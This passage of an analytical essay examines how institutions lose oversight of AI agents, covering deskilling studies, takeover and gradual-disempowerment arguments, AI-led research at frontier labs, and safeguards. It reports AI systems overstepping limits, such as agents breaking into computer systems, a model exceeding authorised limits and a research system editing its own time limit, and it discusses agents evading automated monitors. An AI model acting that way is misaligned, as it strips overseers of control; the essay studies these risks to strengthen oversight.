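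In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors were reallocating their skill. If software reliably detects growths, doctors may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that this becomes unsafe if an institution does not preserve the skills it needs when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating, not definitive.

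*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

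| Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later | When the later period fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While they still used AI on other days |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After AI was gone |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may occur while doctors are using AI and disappear once they stop. That would support premise 5's critics, since a skill that returns within weeks would not make it much harder to take decisions back. But the trial's results for the experienced doctors are also consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case their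 skill was unlikely to decline.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years and also found no decline in unaided detection (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025). As Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors tend to improve over such a long period anyway, and this could hide a loss. In all of these studies the doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves. A planner whose agent draws up the whole plan gets much less practice, so the hospital could lose more skill than any of these clinics did.

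### People who learn with AI help

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills to do it without AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice results even more and largely avoided the lower exam scores.

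In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and they weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an overseer most needs. Some people who asked the assistant for explanations did well. Both experiments used assistants that answered requests and tested people soon after they had learned the material, so they don't measure the effect of working beside an agent for years.

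Institutions may also stop hiring junior staff to learn the work. Junior planners used to learn judgement by drafting plans that a senior colleague corrected, and a hospital with an agent may see no reason to pay for those drafts. Lichtinger and Hosseini's *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025) used employment records from about 285,000 American firms. From early 2023, junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI relative to firms that did not, mainly because the adopters hired fewer junior staff. Senior employment kept growing. Firms that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, and the records don't measure judgement. If the pattern is real, its effect on oversight will appear only when today's senior staff retire.

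### Skill, capacity and the will to intervene

The hospital could become unable to take a decision back even if its planners kept their skills, because it also needs institutional capacity: enough planners to do the work, usable records and another supplier it could turn to. The old planning spreadsheets won't include the ward that opened last year, and the reasons for many bookings may exist only in the supplier's system. Public bodies can lack institutional capacity too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates.

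People who still have the skill to intervene may be unwilling to use it. A hospital might keep all six planners in good practice and still never have them take over, because no manager wants to answer for the operations that would be cancelled during the switch. Skill does seem to make people more willing, since those who know they can take over are less afraid to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Those operators were perhaps too willing to intervene, but they had real control over the process.

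The remedy depends on what has been lost. A planner who is out of practice may need a few weeks to regain the skill, while reopening a closed office may take a year of recruitment. More training may not help if people no longer want to take the decisions back.

### Could the hospital plan next week without the agent?

A delegation is revocable in practice only if whoever has the right to end it could do so and accept the consequences. The hospital's contract may allow it to leave at thirty days' notice, but it might not be able to open its wards once the notice period ends. Wuttke and colleagues call this problem dependency. As a government replaces its staff with AI, lost capability and money already spent make the delegation harder to reverse, even if the system performs badly or the public turns against it. They call the process "failure by success", because the early gains encourage the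 reliance that later causes trouble.

*The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI. Suppose a hospital once had six planners who each worked 35 hours a week, so a plan took 210 hours, and the one remaining planner has only 35. She could copy this week's plan, remove the patients who have gone home and fill the gaps by telephone. If the hospital normally performs 300 planned operations a week and her rough plan allows for 240, it would get through next week by postponing 60.

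The hospital would postpone more operations over the following months. If it took 26 weeks to hire and train five planners, and the shortfall shrank steadily from 60 operations a week to zero, the hospital would postpone about 780 in all. If its planning office had stayed in practice and needed only four weeks to recover, it would postpone about 120.

Suppose the board discovers that the agent wrongly delays ten patients a week, and that each delay is as bad as a postponed operation. Switching the agent off would prevent as much harm as it caused after 78 weeks if the office has closed, and after 12 weeks if it has stayed in practice. A board that expected a corrected agent within a year would therefore switch the agent off if the office had stayed in practice and tolerate the fault if it had closed, even though the fault and the board's legal rights are the same in both cases.

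If human planners would always manage ten fewer operations a week than the agent, switching the agent off would never be worthwhile, and the board should keep using it while looking for a way to correct it. The supplier could still charge more to a hospital that cannot easily leave. If each postponed operation costs the hospital £1,000, the supplier could demand up to £780,000 from a hospital with no planners before leaving became cheaper, compared with £120,000 from one with a working planning office. A second supplier that could take over quickly would reduce both figures, even if the hospital had no planners.

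Dependence also makes it reasonable to approve worse plans. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that rejects every plan keeps the existing arrangement, worth 0, so it should refuse any plan it expects to be worth less. If the planners have left and the best the hospital could do alone is worth −200, the board should accept a plan worth −150. Premise 5 therefore strengthens premise 4, because a right to refuse gives the board less influence when refusing would do more damage.

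### Chess and Go

Chess and Go are the best examples of people keeping a skill after machines surpassed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016. Programs are now far stronger than any person at both games, but people still play professionally and run the federations.

Go players also seem to have improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). The quality of moves rose after superhuman programs appeared, and players tried more new moves. Choi, Kang and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game (*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, 2025).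 Players may therefore have memorised some of the programs' openings, which is a narrower skill than judging unfamiliar positions.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that chess computers, before they surpassed humans, helped players who had few strong human opponents to practise against. But those players did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make those mistakes.

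Stable rules and quick feedback help to explain the improvement in these games. What a player learns this year is still true next year, and a player can enter a lost game into a program that evening, see which move was the mistake, and play on from that position to find out why. A hospital's agent could score a planner's work just as quickly, but only by its own measure of a good plan, and nobody can replay the week to see whether the agent was right.

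Chess players have probably kept their skills mainly because nobody has to use a program's decisions. A player who makes a worse move than a program would have made harms nobody else, and spectators want to watch people. Tournaments ban outside help and try to catch those who use it, so players keep practising and don't fall behind rivals who let a program choose their moves. A hospital that ignored an agent's better plan to keep its planners in practice would make patients wait longer, and no rule stops a competing hospital from using an agent.

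In correspondence chess, which people play remotely over months, the international federation allows players to consult programs. With programs allowed, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. Players still do a lot of analysis, but the differences between them now rarely decide a game.

The chess federations are weaker evidence about authority than about skill. Their officials decide on rules, titles and tournament dates, and chess programs never took over those decisions, so the officials have had nothing to take back. Other institutions share some of the features that protected players' skill. Airlines can let pilots practise in simulators, where feedback is immediate and mistakes hurt nobody. Endoscopists can learn from the laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, though not how many adenomas they missed. A ministry that sets pensions has almost none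 of these features, because the law keeps changing, results take decades to appear, and pensioners would be hurt by mistakes officials made while practising on their own.

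## Whether weak oversight could lead to catastrophe

A hospital that can't take its planning back from an AI agent may harm many patients, but the damage has limits. A regulator can step in, other hospitals can admit the patients, and somebody can eventually rebuild the planning office. Writers on AI risk use "existential catastrophe" for something much worse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

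Weak oversight could contribute to such a catastrophe in two ways. One is takeover, in which AI agents with real authority have aims that differ from their overseers' and nobody notices in time to stop them. The other is gradual disempowerment, in which no agent is hostile, but so many institutions hand decisions over to AI that people can no longer redirect society as a whole. Both arguments need further steps, because the five premises describe how a single institution loses control.

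### Agents with aims of their own

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) outlines the usual case for taking the risk of AI takeover seriously, although Bales doubts parts of it. Some AI systems will probably choose actions that promote a goal, either because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so many of these systems would have a reason to acquire more of both. Developers also don't yet know how to guarantee that a system's goal includes respect for human welfare. Such systems might succeed in seizing power if they were numerous, able to coordinate, more capable than people in many fields, and already running parts of the economy and the armed forces.

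Weak oversight would make it easier for an AI agent to gain resources for its own purposes. If a hospital's agent wanted more computing power, for example, it could include a larger computing budget in a good plan, and a board that approves every plan would approve this one. But an agent confined to one hospital could do only limited harm. A catastrophe would require copies of the agent in many institutions, or an agent able to influence the AI systems that come after it.

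Whether people notice a fault in time also depends on how quickly it spreads. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each had helped build the next, a fault in the July model that nobody found until November could have affected both later models.

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems without permission. These incidents show that agents can act against their developers' wishes, but not that any of them wanted power for its own sake. Bales guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. He also mentions that training might leave systems with firm limits on the means they use, or that it might be easier to give good goals to language models than to earlier designs.

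His main objection concerns what happens after AI systems gain power. He distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment:

- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people
- incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life
- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

AI systems could dominate some people without taking every important decision away from humanity. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the argument that they will is speculative. A critic who wanted to rule out a catastrophic takeover would have to show that agents will stay below that level of power or wouldn't use it against people. Bales doesn't claim to have shown either, but he is right that people who predict a takeover must show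 more than that AI systems will gain some power.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Its first premise is that institutions serve people partly because the institutions depend on them. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers willing to obey.

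The second premise is that AI reduces this dependence. Suppose a government spends £10 billion a year on training workers, who then earn more and pay an extra £15 billion in tax. Even a government that cared only about money would provide the training. If AI agents took over 60% of the work and the extra tax fell to £6 billion, the training would lose the government £4 billion a year. Voters might still insist on it, but they would now have to persuade the government to fund it at a loss.

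Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement of people with AI, just as it can drive companies to cut back on review. States may also fear falling behind their rivals. People might stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which would make replacing people even more attractive.

According to the third premise, economic, cultural and political losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising. A government could tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on their taxes and so had less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

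How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence on a scale of 100, and each loss causes a further loss r times as large. The total loss is

10 / (1 − r).

Suppose people first lose 10 of 100 points of influence to AI, and each loss then causes another r times as large. They lose 20 points in total if r is 0.5 and all 100 if r is 0.9. If losses provoke resistance, r is negative, and at −0.5 people lose fewer than 7 points. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape laws and culture. But governments eventually restricted smoking, so resistance can succeed. Nobody has measured r for AI, and the argument for catastrophe depends heavily on r being close to 1 or higher.

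In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are now and still vote, while AI systems drafted the laws and made most of the investments. In Bales's terms, this would be close to disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy. This step is the most speculative because it assumes no government would be both willing and able to reserve enough for people to live on.

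### Would institutions abandon people they did not need?

Critics can question how well institutions already serve people. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If they are right, ordinary citizens have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume. But the finding also suggests that voting alone protects people poorly, which would make it more important that institutions need them. Critics would still have to show that AI wouldn't make people's position much worse.

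A better objection is that institutions already look after people they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, though few of them work and none are likely to be drafted. But pensioners vote, and their working children care what happens to them, so this doesn't show how governments would behave if hardly anyone worked.

States that depend on oil revenue provide a closer comparison, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments listen less when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil has hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s, when governments in developing countries began to capture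 profits that had gone to foreign companies. To refute the first premise, critics would need evidence that established democracies stay responsive even when they need very little of their citizens' work. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it is only partial evidence because its government still relies on its citizens as workers and taxpayers.

Critics might also reply that people with capable agents would notice the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that an agent can do exactly what its user asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. In the earlier example of two rival firms, a loyal agent would advise each firm to stop reviewing its work, although both would gain if both reviewed. The critics' reply therefore holds only if agents help people make and enforce agreements, as well as serving each user faithfully.

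### What AI companies measure

Both arguments matter most at the companies whose models help build later models, because a fault there could spread to every institution that uses those models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop).

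At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

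Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The 80% figure is weaker evidence about control than the 26% figure, because an engineer can decide exactly what a program should do and still have the agent write it.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's own data, which give this some support. Agents rarely did high-level planning, and more than half of the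 successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might involve correcting a serious error or answering a simple question, so the figure doesn't show how well people were checking the work.

All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. By those central estimates, progress without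 AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model helped them work up to 12 times as fast. It also warned that its own calculation, which relies on tasks that are easy to check, could overstate real progress.

The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but outsiders then have to defer to METR. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR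 accepts no payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

Faster research also puts pressure on oversight. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change takes 80 hours to build and 20 hours to review. If agents build it ten times faster, the total falls to 28 hours, 20 of which are review. Building it instantly would save only another 8 hours, while halving the review time would save 10. A company in a hurry then has more to gain from cutting review than from speeding up its agents.

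### When AI tests and corrects AI

Anthropic can't rely on people to watch all its agents. Raj reports that about 30,000 of them were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and sends about 50 of the highest-priority ones to people.

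If a system selects 50 of 100,000 agent transcripts for people to review, the value of that review depends almost entirely on how it chooses them. Suppose 20 of the 100,000 contain a serious attempt to evade control. If the system ranks the transcripts perfectly, people will see all 20. If it ranks them randomly, people have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one. If an AI system does the ranking and has the same blind spot as the agents, the result could be worse than random.

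A similar problem arises when AI helps to correct AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that do some of this research, which it calls automated alignment researchers. OpenAI also expects that an automated AI researcher could work on safety and alignment. Suppose such an agent proposes a way to make the next model more honest, and another AI model scores the result. If both models mistake a candid tone for honesty, the score will rise even though the new model is no more honest. The new model may then help to judge its successor. If it makes the same mistake, its judgments will agree with those of the earlier models even though they are all wrong.

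AI's help can still be useful despite the circular dependence, since people can often confirm the specific faults it finds. When it finds none, they need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

That outside evidence can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because the model had done so well on them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees probably knew the model's weaknesses well, but they were judging their own employer's product.

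By November the question had become more pressing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. This is her interpretation of the policy, and McCandlish says Anthropic plans to publish its own assessment.

### Do people at AI companies still decide?

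There is good evidence that people still make the important decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both of the resulting studies. The test covered only two studies, though, and the reviewers were unusually well placed to judge them because they had already worked on the same questions. A company that uses agents to answer new questions won't always have reviewers like that.

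OpenAI's decisions to stop work are stronger evidence, because they delayed the company and probably cost it money. After the first of the summer's incidents, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In September it again paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI has evidently continued the series, since Hong's tests of everyday work at Epoch AI covered GPT-6.2 Astra.

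These decisions count against the claim that agents already control OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that people could redirect AI development as a whole, because OpenAI could restrict one kind of model and still keep most of its research going. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August, the number of chips allocated to them fell by about 59% the following week, while the number allocated to other models rose by about 17%. That rise made up for most of the decline because the other models had more chips to begin with.

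Competition between companies makes a broader slowdown harder. According to an open letter reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, every AI company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while METR was still collecting the evidence that his own company had doubled its pace. He may sincerely want a slowdown that he doesn't think Anthropic can achieve by itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of pressure, although rival companies would face it even if no agent did any research.

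Highly capable agents could also weaken employees' influence over AI companies. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic. As long as a company needs its researchers, it has a reason to listen when they threaten to leave. If agents could do nearly all of their work, the company could ignore them without losing much research, even if the agents did exactly what its leaders wanted.

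### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind both arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they think many jobs will come to consist of directing and monitoring AI systems. On this view, institutions will have time to learn from small failures before they face large ones.

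The comparison fits hospitals and ministries better than it fits AI companies. Regulators, old computer systems and patients who can sue all slow a hospital down. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster research inside a few companies doesn't mean faster change elsewhere, and METR's warning about easily checked tasks supports them. But to answer the fear of takeover, they would have to show that a very capable agent inside an AI company couldn't do irreversible harm before the rest of society had adopted it.

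Slow adoption is a less complete answer to gradual disempowerment, which could itself take decades. A hospital that closes its planning office over ten years ends up with as few planners as one that closes it in a year. The slower hospital has more chances to notice the loss and change course, but defenders of the normal-technology view would have to show that institutions use those chances.

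## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that could help people keep control of AI agents, from scheduled breaks to deliberately planted errors. They think institutions should combine several, because no single measure is enough. Experiments directly support a few of these measures, but the evidence for many others is indirect or comes from simpler systems. All of them take time or money, or make the agent less useful.

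### Premise 1: giving agents work that people can check

Premise 1 is weaker if an institution limits its agents to work that people can verify. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the right amount of delegation depends partly on how easily the result can be verified and whether it can be undone. A client doesn't need to trust whoever wrote a formal proof, because a computer can check it. Open-ended research is harder to check, so it requires either a supplier the client trusts or extensive supervision. An agent that drafts an email needs less control than one that sends it, because a draft can still be discarded. In the hospital, considering verifiability and reversibility might lead to the following rules.

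| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Swapping two nurses' shifts next month: the agent acts alone | Paying an invoice: software compares it with the order before any money leaves |
| **Hard to check** | Ordering the waiting list: the agent proposes and people examine a sample | Closing a ward: people decide |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. The hospital's agent could list the 40 bookings that differ from last week's plan instead of sending the board all 3,000. But if the agent postpones the same three patients every week, a list of changes would omit them, so it should also show who has waited longest.

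People overseeing an AI system need results they can check, not just explanations. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an experiment with 220 clinicians. The clinicians chose antidepressants for written cases, and their choices became less accurate when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation. The explanation gave them a reason to agree but no way to find out that the recommendation was wrong.

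An agent must also be unable to change the limits placed on it. Passi and Singh describe the company Sakana AI's 2024 test of a system for automating research. When experiments exceeded the time limit the company had set for each one, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The main drawback of this approach is that the institution gives up the agent's help where the capability gap is widest. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but do not report a trial of it, so they have no figures for how much an institution would lose. The case for the approach is that checking work can be much easier than producing it, which is well established for proofs and staffing rules but not for the overall quality of a plan.

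### Premises 2 and 3: keeping overseers' judgement in use

An overseer may do best to approve most of what a good agent proposes, but the institution still benefits from knowing when she would have decided differently. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's. This prevents anchoring and leaves a record to analyse later.

Researchers call features like this cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think about a question before accepting an answer. Other versions delay the AI's suggestion or show it only if the user asks. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which such features significantly reduced overreliance on AI, compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. They helped most among people with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy effortful thinking. Overreliance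 would also fall if users rejected every proposal, so a hospital that tried this should count the good proposals its staff reject as well as the bad ones they catch.

Users dislike these features. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced overreliance most. A supplier that chooses features by customer ratings would probably remove these, so a hospital that wants them may have to require them in its contract.

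Planted errors test whether overseers are still paying attention. Airport security staff already use a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this method for overseeing automated decisions but gives no figures on how much it improves detection. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

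The method gives clearer results for people who review many proposals. Suppose the hospital plants one fault in the board's papers each month and the board catches 9 of 12. The 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 43% to 95%, so the hospital has learned little. If the nurse who approves daily changes sees one planted fault on each of 200 shifts and catches 150, the interval narrows to about 69% to 81%. In both cases, somebody has to remove the faults before they affect a patient. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that managers could use the scores for workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop measuring what it once did when it becomes a target. A nurse under pressure to score well might learn what planted faults look like and miss the real ones.

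An institution can also make the agent pause before consequential steps. Mitchell and colleagues propose requiring explicit verification at these points, perhaps with a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Pauses have to be rare to work. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after seeing many requests, which is a reason to save pauses for irreversible steps.

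The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, gives the most specific advice on workload and blame. It recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods after demanding decisions. It also recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. The checklist reports no trials of these measures. If workload is capped, somebody has to deal with the proposals that the reviewer no longer has time to review.

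There is better evidence that oversight suffers without such protection. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change a person's group. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

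Formal protection may not be enough either. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A nurse with a written right to stop the agent may still not use that right if she knows her manager wants the beds filled.

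### Premise 4: keeping control of the decision

A board can reserve some decisions for itself, such as closing a ward or changing which patients have priority. This costs little, but the agent still influences the options the board chooses from. To reduce that influence, the board could ask for plans from several sources that have not seen one another's work, such as the agent, a rival supplier's agent and a human planner. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that research teams that include AI decide in advance when to collect independent judgements before anyone communicates, and how to investigate disagreements. The hospital would have to pay for the second supplier and the planner, and would gain much less if both suppliers used the same underlying model.

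Delegations could also expire. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose proposals the EDPS summarises, recommends fixed terms or rotation for the people who oversee automated systems, so that they don't start to favour the provider's interests. A hospital could apply fixed terms to the agent as well, ending its mandate for each field, such as operating theatres, after a year unless the board votes to renew it. Under an ordinary contract, the delegation would continue if the board did nothing. But an expiry date protects the board only if the hospital has an alternative to the agent. If the hospital could not run its theatres without the agent, the members would vote to renew whatever they thought of its work.

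Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes delegating by degrees. The organisation combines the agent's recommendation with one from an independent process that it has already validated:

action = α × (agent's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

Here α is the weight on the agent, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the α in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the agent recommends keeping 40 beds free for emergencies, the hospital's own forecaster recommends 60, and α is 0.75, the hospital keeps 45. The organisation adjusts α mainly according to verified results and the risk involved, and gives little weight to the agent's stated confidence.

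In Dixon's simulations, this policy did better than five simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did better. He also tested the policy on historical market data, but neither test is evidence about hospitals. The formula suits quantities such as beds or money, but not decisions such as whether to close a ward, where there is no sensible compromise. It also requires the hospital to keep producing forecasts without the agent.

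### Premise 5: practising without the agent

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work unaided, and that organisations rotate them between tasks with and without AI. The EDPS checklist recommends occasionally testing the decisions operators make without the system. These are sensible responses to Bainbridge's argument, but it isn't clear how much practice is enough. The Polish endoscopists' unaided detection fell even though they still worked without AI on some days. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work didn't prevent it.

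A rehearsal tests the whole institution as well as its people. Once a quarter, the hospital could gather staff who have worked as planners to draw up a week's plan by hand. The wards would still follow the agent's plan, so no patient would wait longer, and the board would have a second plan to compare with the agent's. Each rehearsal would take 210 hours, so four would take 840 hours, about half of one planner's working year.

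An exercise on paper won't reveal that the ward telephone list is out of date or that only the supplier can open the booking records. A live rehearsal would, but some patients would have their operations postponed. In the earlier example, the one remaining planner's rough plan postponed 60 of the week's 300 operations. If the hospital rehearsed with only 30 operations, it might postpone about six.

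### What the law asks of the person on duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human oversight of a "high-risk" AI system has to make possible. In the version that appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes changes up to July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies
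- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border work.

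The clause on automation bias is weaker than it may look, because an overseer could be fully aware of the bias and still approve a faulty plan. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias, so a hospital would do better to let its staff work through real failures than to tell them about the bias.

These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 might not apply to a bed planner. They also argue that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each company's role is clear.

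It is also uncertain whether anyone will test what overseers can do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have attended a course. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers counted the errors they caught and the bad decisions they overrode. Such a test measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it is expensive, requires specialists, and may need repeating after each update. Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists first and adding a test where the results are unclear. Official standards were still being developed when they wrote, and they warned that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

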